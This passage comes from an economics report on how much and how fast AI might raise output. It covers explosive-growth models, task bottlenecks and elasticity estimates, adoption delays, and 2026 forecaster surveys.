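Restrepo's figures, however, imply growth that most people would call explosive. The world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. If that continued, output would eventually grow by 29 percent a year, or close to 40 percent with automated science and a β of 3. His model has no singularity because it fixes the growth of computing power in advance, so a richer economy can't build chips faster. Davidson and colleagues assume that it can. Their assumption seems more realistic, since companies already build more data centres when they expect AI to earn more, at least until chip factories or power stations run short.

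Restrepo also finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero. Each worker earns at most the value of the computing power that could do the same job. Total wages would still be no lower than before AI, since people could always trade among themselves as if AI did not exist. He notes that this argument fails if AI competes with people for some finite resource. Trammell and Korinek include land in one version of their model, and in that version wages can fall to zero.

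### Would the data show it coming?

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) tests whether economic data show signs of approaching explosive growth. If machines were about to drive growth by themselves, they would already be replacing workers easily. Growth would be rising, capital's share of income would be heading towards 100 percent, and information technology would be a fast-growing share of capital. In the 2015 first version, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

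Trammell and Korinek report that one of them updated the analysis to 2025 and the conclusions did not change. They also looked at the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence of machines driving their own expansion. Axios reported that US workers' share of income fell to a record low of 53 percent in 2026. The fall is in the predicted direction, but the share is still far from zero, and other causes could explain the decline.

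The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows these indicators and adds others, including real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them high interest. Interest rates could therefore rise before growth does if investors expected explosive growth.

Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting an explosion driven by automated production than one driven by research. An explosion driven by automated production would need years of visible factory-building. AI could speed up research inside a few companies for some time before much of the effect appeared in GDP. Nordhaus's results are therefore decent evidence that no explosion is under way, but weak evidence about the next ten years.

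### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming that AI can do nearly all work. These judgements are compatible because the chance that at least one objection is right can be much higher than the chance for any single objection. Suppose five objections each have a 15 percent chance of being right and the other four each have a 5 percent chance (invented figures). If they are independent, the chance that all nine are wrong is 36 percent. It is higher if the objections tend to be right or wrong together, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect.

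Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life but did not raise growth above its usual rate, so a sceptic can reasonably expect the same of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those technologies turned labour into something an economy can build. The reply is sound, but it also means that the prediction has never been tested in a modern economy, which they give as a reason not to be confident in it.

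**Physical limits.** Limited resources must eventually stop growth, and the dispute is about when. People use less than a five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, and towns and buildings cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if output could grow only in proportion to the land it used, it could increase more than fiftyfold before the land ran out. At 30 percent growth a year, a fiftyfold increase would take about 15 years.

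Scarce resources could slow growth well before they stop it. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can't build. Today those inputs are mostly labour, which receives about two-thirds of income, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year produces growth of 1.5 percent. Full automation would leave only natural resources, which receive less than 5 percent of income. With a share of 5 percent, the same technological progress would produce growth of 20 percent, about thirteen times faster than today but still below 30 percent. The model also assumes that the resource share stays at 5 percent. If land and minerals are harder to replace than the model assumes, their share will rise and growth will slow.

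Factories and power stations also take time to build. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached 15 percent in its best years, and Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling that peak rate is not far-fetched when AI helps with construction. But China was catching up with countries that had already solved most of the technical problems.

**Regulation.** Governments could restrict the training of large models, ban AI from some jobs or limit the data that developers may use. The huge data centres that AI now requires make such rules easier to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the rules would last, because the gains from breaking them would be enormous and better software keeps lowering the cost of training. They cite Britain, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament repealed them by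 the 1840s.

The British case shows that it is hard to keep a technology from foreign rivals. It is weaker evidence about rules on who may treat patients or judge court cases at home, which a foreign rival can't easily undermine. Many governments could allow AI in general and still require humans in enough jobs to slow growth considerably.

Some experiments take a long time regardless of how many researchers there are. A clinical trial of a drug, for example, takes years. If much of science is like this, research has a maximum speed, and automation only brings research closer to it. Trammell and Korinek reply that the maximum might rise as technology improves, but admit that "today we can only speculate" about how much. They add that useful data often come from ordinary economic activity, so research may not be able to get far ahead of the economy.

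*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a partial answer for AI research, where the scarce inputs include computing power and data, and higher output can pay for more of both. But money can't shorten a clinical trial in the same way, so the time experiments take seems the strongest objection to explosive growth driven by research alone. This objection is much weaker for automated production, because an economy can copy existing machines without new experiments.

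The need for profit might also limit how fast the economy grows. Companies pay for research because they expect to earn money from an invention before a rival improves on it. If improvements arrived every week, companies couldn't recover the cost of one before the next replaced it. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this effect keeps growth steady, and one in which partly automating research lowers growth. Governments could fund the research instead, so this limit is easier to remove than the others.

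### Which parameters have data behind them?

Economists have measured several of the parameters, but always in economies where people do most of the work.

| Parameter | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Savings rate | Good data: around 20 percent in Western countries, higher in East Asia |
| Cost of an AI worker | Known chip prices, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ at least tenfold |
| Cost of robots | Prices of today's industrial robots, which can do only a few tasks |
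| Returns to research | Estimates for the US economy and some industries, all for human researchers |
| Natural resources' share of income | Below 5 percent now; no data for a much larger economy |
| Elasticity between machines and workers | Many estimates, mostly below one, all for today's machines |
| Maximum speed of research | None |

Whether automating production would lead to rapid growth depends mainly on what AI workers and robots will cost. A research-driven explosion depends on the returns to research, which nobody has measured for machines. Erdil and Besiroglu think a thorough study of robot costs could reduce some of this uncertainty fairly soon. They are less sure how to estimate the economic value of intelligence well above the human level, which their calculations leave out and which could make growth much faster.

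## How far do tasks that AI cannot do limit the gain?

Tasks that AI cannot do limit the gain greatly if all other tasks depend on them, but very little if people can make do with less of them. The office that drafts and checks reports was a small example. Economists apply the idea to a whole economy using a production function, a formula for how much output the economy gets from a given amount of each task.

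### The constant-elasticity function

Korinek and colleagues, like many economists who model AI, use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = [ω₁^(1/σ) × y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ω₂^(1/σ) × y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines do. The weights ω (omega) are the tasks' shares of total spending before AI, and they add up to one. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, called "constant" because it doesn't change with the amount of each task done. It is also the same for every pair of tasks.

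Suppose 100 workers are the only scarce input, there are two equally important tasks, and each worker can do one unit of either. If σ is 0.5, the function simplifies to

Y = 4 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂)

With 50 workers on each task, output is 100. Suppose AI can then do an unlimited amount of the first task at no cost, so 1/y₁ falls to zero and output becomes 4 × y₂. Output is 200 if only the original 50 workers do the second task, and 400 if the 50 displaced workers join them. Further improvements in AI's performance of the first task do not increase output.

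More generally, if a share s of tasks becomes free, σ is below one and labour can move freely, output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 22 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

As the elasticity σ approaches one, the gain grows without limit. The elasticity matters fairly little when AI does a fifth of the work, but when AI does nine-tenths, it determines whether the economy becomes very rich or vastly richer than that.

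Automating the last tasks adds the most output. At an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, and going from half to nine-tenths multiplies it by another 25. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of essential tasks.

These multiples are on the high side for any given elasticity, because the calculation assumes that AI costs nothing to run, that nothing except labour is scarce, and that a redundant accountant can become a nurse or an electrician.

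### Baumol's cost disease

When the elasticity is below one, a task that gets cheaper takes up less of total spending:

task's share of spending = ω × (cost of the task / price of a unit of output)^(1 − σ)

If AI makes half of all tasks ten times cheaper and σ is 0.5, those tasks fall from 50 to 24 percent of spending. If they become a hundred times cheaper, they fall to 9 percent. People buy more of the cheaper tasks, but not enough to offset the lower price. The rest of their money goes to the tasks AI can't do, and the economy can then grow only about as fast as those tasks improve.

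Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. A nurse may look after no more patients than fifty years ago, but hospitals must pay wages that compete with those in industries where productivity has risen, so nursing gets more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The "disease" doesn't make people poorer, since they can afford more of both. Jones (2025) applies the idea to AI and concludes that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

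### Why adding up savings goes wrong

This shift in spending is what makes Hulten's theorem less accurate for large savings, since the theorem treats the shares as fixed. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, derive a correction from how the shares change. In an economy where labour moves freely and the goods have no other inputs, it is

change in log output ≈ s × log(A) + ½ × s × (1 − s) × (σ − 1) × (log A)²

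where A is the number of times cheaper the task becomes. The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second is negative when σ is below one, so the theorem overstates gains and understates losses.

But the direction of the error depends on how the economist measures the saving. Acemoglu's formula multiplies a task's share by the percentage fall in its cost, a fall that can never exceed 100 percent. Adhikari (2026) points out in *The AI Productivity Gap* that this shortcut is accurate for small savings but understates large ones. The table shows both errors when half of all tasks become cheaper and σ is 0.5.

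| Fall in cost of half the tasks | True output | Sum using logarithms | Sum using percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times cheaper | 1.37 times | 1.41 times | 1.25 times |
| 10 times cheaper | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.45 times |
| 100 times cheaper | 3.3 times | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| Free | 4 times | Infinite | 1.5 times |

For savings of around 27 percent, like those in Acemoglu's forecast, neither error matters much. But Adhikari reports that Anthropic's records of Claude use imply that people finish tasks 9 to 12 times faster, a range where the two sums give very different answers. Anthropic's own estimate from those records is 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which falls to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after adjustments for bottlenecks and for tasks where Claude fails. (The time savings are Claude's own estimates.)

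Using real data, Baqaee and Farhi also calculate that total factor productivity in the United States grew by 20 percentage points less between 1948 and 2014 because spending shifted towards industries that improved slowly. The same effect makes losses larger. Allowing for it nearly triples the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s, from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. By the same logic, Jones warns that an AI that is superhuman only at hacking might add modestly to GDP but could do enormous harm by breaking one essential system.

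### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure bottlenecks. It calls essential tasks "weak links", an idea from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, which is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Jones and Tonetti's model uses the CES function with an elasticity of 0.3. In the model, firms assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and judge when firms automated them. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

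They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have been weak links that limited the gain.

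Next, they considered how much unlimited AI would add to GDP today. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by only about 1 percent. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19 percent (the paper gives 18).

The 19 percent gain is low partly because the calculation holds all other inputs fixed, so the displaced office workers produce nothing. If every input could move freely to the remaining tasks, as in the two-task example, the gain would be 78 percent. The assumption about whether inputs can move therefore affects the estimate about as much as the elasticity does.

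Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future, including automated research. One version continues the pattern of US private business, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Above 6 percent by 2030, near 10 percent by 2040 |
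| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite output before 2060 |
| If 3 percent of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent |

In the private-business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes, and growth in the computer version does start at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the usual US rate.

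The results are less certain than the table suggests. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on machines' yearly lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper also warns that its numbers may change.

The private-business version is also very close to a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate test for the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite gets there. Growth eventually explodes if this ratio is above one:

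(people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / current growth rate

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For private business, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or 0.98. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.7, the value Korinek and colleagues use, the ratio would be (0.5 + 1.7/0.5) / 3, or 1.3. Even with a ratio just below one, growth would very slowly climb to 19 percent a year. In this model, weak links mostly delay the acceleration and prevent it only if some tasks can never be automated.

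Critics who expect growth to accelerate quickly dispute the timing of automation more than the claim that tasks AI cannot do limit growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

### Where the estimates of the elasticity come from

The commonly used elasticity of 0.5 comes from a single study of Danish firms. Humlum (2019), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, used records from 1995 to 2015 to estimate how firms without robots changed their mix of production workers, tech workers and other staff when relative wages changed. A firm that barely changes its mix when one group gets more expensive presumably can't swap that group's tasks for others. Humlum estimated an elasticity of 0.49, with a standard error of 0.09. Acemoglu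 and Restrepo assumed 0.5 in a 2022 paper, and Korinek and colleagues trace their value to the same estimate.

That standard error gives a 95 percent range of about 0.31 to 0.67. If half of all tasks became free, output would rise 2.7-fold at the low end of that range and 8.3-fold at the high end. A bigger worry is that Humlum compared three broad groups of workers inside firms, while the figure used in the models has to cover thousands of tasks across the whole economy. Customers can also switch products. Baqaee and Farhi note that the outputs of different industries tend to be complements, while those of rival firms in one industry tend to be substitutes.

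Some estimates of the elasticity of substitution between tasks are above one. Korinek and colleagues cite one by Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), who compared occupations. A value above one may be right for moderate changes in cost but not for extreme ones, because a single free task would then make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use this to argue for a value below one.

The paper bases its own value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, on research into how easily capital replaces labour. One review argues for an average capital–labour elasticity of 0.3, and recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. When labour gets expensive, firms can buy more machines for tasks that machines already do, and they can also give machines new tasks. Capital–labour estimates include both responses, so σ should be lower than these estimates, and 0.3 is a judgement about how much lower.

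The elasticity of substitution can be high between a machine and a worker but low between tasks. A welding robot may be a near-perfect substitute for a welder, but a car still needs both welding and paint. Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, found that robots replace production workers more easily than capital goods in general do.

Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has become vastly cheaper and more widely used. If the elasticity were above one, the share should have kept rising.

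Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but US growth has not sped up. This is weaker evidence for an elasticity below one than the falling share is. Even with an elasticity of one, making 3 percent of the economy 100 million times cheaper would multiply output by only about 1.7. Over fifty years, that adds 1.1 percentage points a year, which could easily fit within the growth that occurred.

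### Does the past elasticity apply to general-purpose AI?

There is a good case that past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between tasks also apply to AI, because the elasticity depends on what a product requires, not on who does the work. A hospital needs both diagnosis and nursing, whether a doctor or an AI makes the diagnosis. Electricity, engines and computers also transformed production, and the estimates come from economies that had already adopted them.

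Over decades, the elasticity could be well above the measured values, though probably still below one for the economy as a whole. Humlum's figure reflects ordinary differences in wages, but the models apply it to tasks that become almost free. When a task gets that cheap, firms may redesign the whole process to use more of it and less of everything else. For example, companies did not send more letters when electronic messages became free.

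Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues more broadly that parameters fitted to the past forty years may not hold with AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice inventions earn the most at a bottleneck, so researchers would concentrate there. AI could also act as a digital workforce that companies expand at will, or help people do the bottleneck tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a related process, in which machines improve with data. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows towards those with little data, and automation keeps spreading.

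Only the redesign argument is about the elasticity, σ. Directed research and digital workers would instead make the bottleneck tasks cheaper, which could happen even if σ stayed at 0.3.

### Will any task stay out of reach?

People debating bottlenecks often confuse how strongly the remaining tasks hold back output with whether any tasks will remain. The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines only the first. Growth can be explosive even when bottlenecks are very strong, as in Jones and Tonetti's case of full automation. There can also be a ceiling when bottlenecks are weak, if a few tasks will always need people.

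The maximum gain might be large even if AI cannot do some tasks. Suppose 5 percent of tasks always needed people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3. Making the other 95 percent free would multiply output by 3.6 if the inputs to the remaining tasks stayed fixed, and by 72 if labour were the only scarce input and everyone could move to those tasks.

Jones and Tonetti think people are likely to keep some work for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Restrepo replies that AI could eventually do all such work, given enough computing power and machines to carry out its instructions. He asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

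He also questions whether every remaining task would matter for growth. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work expands or becomes immensely valuable. He calls it supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it. Energy and food are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. The CES function with σ below one doesn't capture this distinction, because professional sport is as essential in it as electricity. If the last 3 percent of tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model were mostly sport and live music, growth would not have to fall to 0.5 percent.

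Whether robots can do physical work is a more immediate question than whether people will still want a human touch, since software alone can't rewire a building. If AI did the work of all cognitive occupations (about 62 percent of US workers) at no cost, and those workers could all move to other jobs, the formula for free tasks implies that output would rise to about 4 times its current level at an elasticity of 0.3 and 7 times at 0.5. Both are below Russell's tenfold gain, and both would be smaller still in poorer countries, where a larger share of workers do manual work.

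## How fast do the gains arrive?

The gains from AI will probably arrive well after AI becomes able to do the work. Firms need time to find profitable uses, and more time to change how they operate. US factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity. Russell's estimate of $13,500 trillion does not account for this delay.

### Three delays

AI produces a gain only after three delays. The capability delay lasts until AI can do the task well enough. The cost delay then lasts until AI costs no more than a person. Finally, the reorganisation delay lasts until firms have rebuilt their work around AI.

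Suppose an insurer pays clerks $8 to process each claim. An AI system that does the job for $10, including checking, saves nothing. If the price falls to $4, the insurer saves $400,000 a year on 100,000 claims. But connecting the system to old records and retraining staff costs $1 million, which takes two and a half years to recover. If next year's system will be easier to install, the insurer may do better to wait. Even with the system in place, customers won't get their money sooner if each processed claim waits a week for a supervisor.

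*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, also separates the one-off cost of adjusting to AI from the cost of running it. Outsiders can track running costs through chip prices, but nobody can observe adjustment costs directly, so the reorganisation delay is the hardest of the three to forecast.

### Electricity and computers

Thomas Edison's company opened its first New York power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. The surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

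Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came when factories gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings. Few owners would scrap a working factory to do this, so most waited until their old buildings wore out.

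Computers followed a similar path. Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971 and IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The US productivity boom began only in the mid-1990s, and even then it was easy to miss. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, points out that the boom was well under way in 1998, when Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine.

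For computers, the delay was about 25 years counting from the microprocessor, or about 45 counting from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a 25-year delay would end in 2047 and a 40-year delay in 2062. Two cases are too few to support a forecast, but they show that a transformative technology can barely show up in the statistics for decades.

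### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can even fall at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper. Firms that adopt a major technology spend a lot of working time on training, new procedures and reorganised data. These are investments, but national statistics mostly leave them out:

true output = measured output + uncounted investment

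Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the ten workers have produced something valuable. Two years later the redesign is complete, and all 100 workers produce 120 units a year. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, which overstates the improvement because the statistics ignore the earlier investment. Plotted over time, the dip and later rise look like a J.

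Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure when they count intangible investments related to computer hardware and software.

A dip is not evidence that a boom will follow, however, because a failed AI project also uses up working time and produces the same early statistics. There is also a limit to how large a gain the J-curve can hide. For a 3 percent rise in US output to go unmeasured, firms would need to be making uncounted investments worth 3 percent of GDP, or about $1 trillion a year. That is more than the country now spends on data centres and the equipment inside them.

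### What a delay does to the present value

If the whole of Russell's yearly gain arrives n years late, then

PV = $13,480 trillion / 1.05ⁿ

At Russell's 5 percent discount rate, a delay of 20 years divides the total by 2.65 and leaves about $5,100 trillion. The table shows other cases at the same rate.

| When the gain arrives | Present value |
|---|---|
| Immediately | $13,500 trillion |
| All at once after 10 years | $8,300 trillion |
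| All at once after 20 years | $5,100 trillion |
| All at once after 40 years | $1,900 trillion |
| In equal yearly steps over 50 years | $5,000 trillion |
| Nothing for 20 years, then equal steps over 50 | $1,900 trillion |

A 20-year delay reduces the figure slightly more than lowering Russell's target from $100,000 per person to the EU's average living standard.

The 50-year phase-in is a less conservative assumption than it sounds, because equal annual steps add $13.5 trillion of output in the first year, nearly 18 percent of the world economy of 2016. If world output instead reached the same level by growing at a steady 4.7 percent a year for 50 years, most of the gain would come late and the present value would be about $3,300 trillion.

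### The evidence in 2026

AI use is spreading fast but remains shallow. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, and another survey in which about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries found that 69 percent of businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The two business figures probably differ partly because of firm size, since larger firms use AI more. None of these percentages measures how much work people do with AI.

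The fullest official review is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026, number 2026-074), based mostly on analysis completed in June. They conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

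US productivity has grown faster than usual since late 2022, but researchers disagree about why. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a few industries account for most of it and that AI adoption explains little. CSIS concludes in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. In March 2026, however, after a large upward revision to the data, aleximas concluded that AI gains were starting to show.

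The evidence so far favours the sceptics, but it is a weak guide to future gains. The usage data behind Korinek and colleagues' scenarios imply a total TFP gain of about 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026. Spread over three and a half years, that is around 0.1 percentage points a year, far too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity. Economists would see almost no effect at this stage whether AI was about to spread quickly or slowly.

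Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US firms and found that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. The benefits seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. If so, formulas that add up savings on existing tasks miss part of the benefit. But executives may also be too optimistic about a tool they chose to buy.

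### Why investment is not a productivity gain

The AI boom is much easier to see in investment than in productivity, and investment adds to GDP whether or not it proves useful. Building a data centre, for example, adds the same amount to GDP in the year of construction even if the centre then sits empty, but the centre can make people more productive only if it is used.

Much of the spending also goes abroad. GDP counts domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $75 of that buys foreign equipment, GDP rises by $25.

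In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated the total effect of the data-centre boom using the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model, a set of 284 equations describing the US economy. He compared actual spending with a scenario in which spending stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that, so the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

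The effect comes to about 0.6 percent with the addition of the rise in share prices that came with the boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Furman left any productivity benefits out of the simulation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". The model implies that if data-centre building and share prices both fell back, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

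Headlines give a stronger impression of AI's effect on growth. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with computer investment up 37.4 percent, but that home building shrank as data centres crowded it out. In 2025 Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of that year (Fortune, 2025). That share does not subtract imports or allow for what would have happened otherwise. Furman guessed at the time that, without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth.

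### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of five groups, who forecast the average yearly growth of US real GDP for 2025 to 2030 and 2045 to 2050. The survey was run with the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026, and included superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents gave one forecast for the future they expected and others for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts, with AI industry and policy professionals combined as "AI experts".

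| Group | Sample | 2045–2050, as expected | 2025–2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

These forecasts are remarkably low for the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The survey also counted a capability as achieved only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. The scenario therefore removes most delays caused by limited capability or high cost. Anyone who still expects 3.5 percent growth must expect slow reorganisation, strong bottlenecks or other serious drags on the economy. Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also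 mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

The median forecasts are very uncertain. For 2045–2050 with rapid progress, economists' typical 80 percent range for growth runs from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will exist. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that respondents who forecast high growth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs.

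The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel, which began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In April and May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they would first do so. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

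The median expert put the chance at 80 percent. If it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier and a one-in-four chance of 2065 or later. The median superforecaster said 2047. The summary gives no total sample size for this round, but 264 of the experts and superforecasters had also answered in 2025. Among the experts in that group, the share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38 to 53 percent.

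If Russell's gain began in 2050, its present value in 2026 would be about $4,200 trillion. It would be $7,100 trillion if the gain began in 2039, and $2,000 trillion if it began in 2065. Even these figures assume that firms reorganise instantly. They also assume that robots are ready, which is a separate assumption because the panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work.

The forecasts of AI's abilities may be too cautious. Panellists expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person three to four hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

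Small differences in wording also matter. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the panel's report presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress. Panellists had instead estimated what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute has since corrected the text.

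In June and July 2026 the panel forecast growth in rich and poor countries separately. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. For emerging and developing economies the median was close to 6 percent, about the same as their average growth in the 2000s. This counts against Russell's scenario, because incomes in those countries have the furthest to rise. At 6 percent a year, an economy takes about 40 years to grow tenfold.

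### Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

AI has some advantages over electricity. Factories had to wait for power stations, cables and new buildings, while AI runs over networks and on devices that most offices already have. A developer can improve the product for every customer on the same day. The Census Bureau's measure of AI use by firms grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

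AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also do part of the reorganising, which electric motors could not do for factories. An agent can write the software that connects a new system to an old database, convert the records and test the result. That might greatly reduce the insurer's $1 million installation cost.

Falling prices also shorten the delay caused by high costs. If AI cost five times as much as human labour, the limit in the panel's definition, its cost would fall to the human level in about eight months at a 13-fold annual decline, which is Epoch AI's estimate for a fixed benchmark score. It would take six and a half years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, as Aghion and Bunel assumed for computing. Prices may not fall smoothly, though. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips.

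Cheaper AI and better agents do little to resolve who is liable when AI makes a mistake. Before dismissing its radiologists, a hospital will want to know who would pay damages if an AI system misread a scan and the patient died. Courts and insurers take years to settle such questions. Many professions also require a licensed person to sign off on the work, and licence holders have good reason to defend that requirement.

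Gains in physical work arrive more slowly still, because robots, factories and power plants have to be built first. Agents can draw up the plans for a robot factory in an afternoon, but that doesn't speed up the delivery of concrete.

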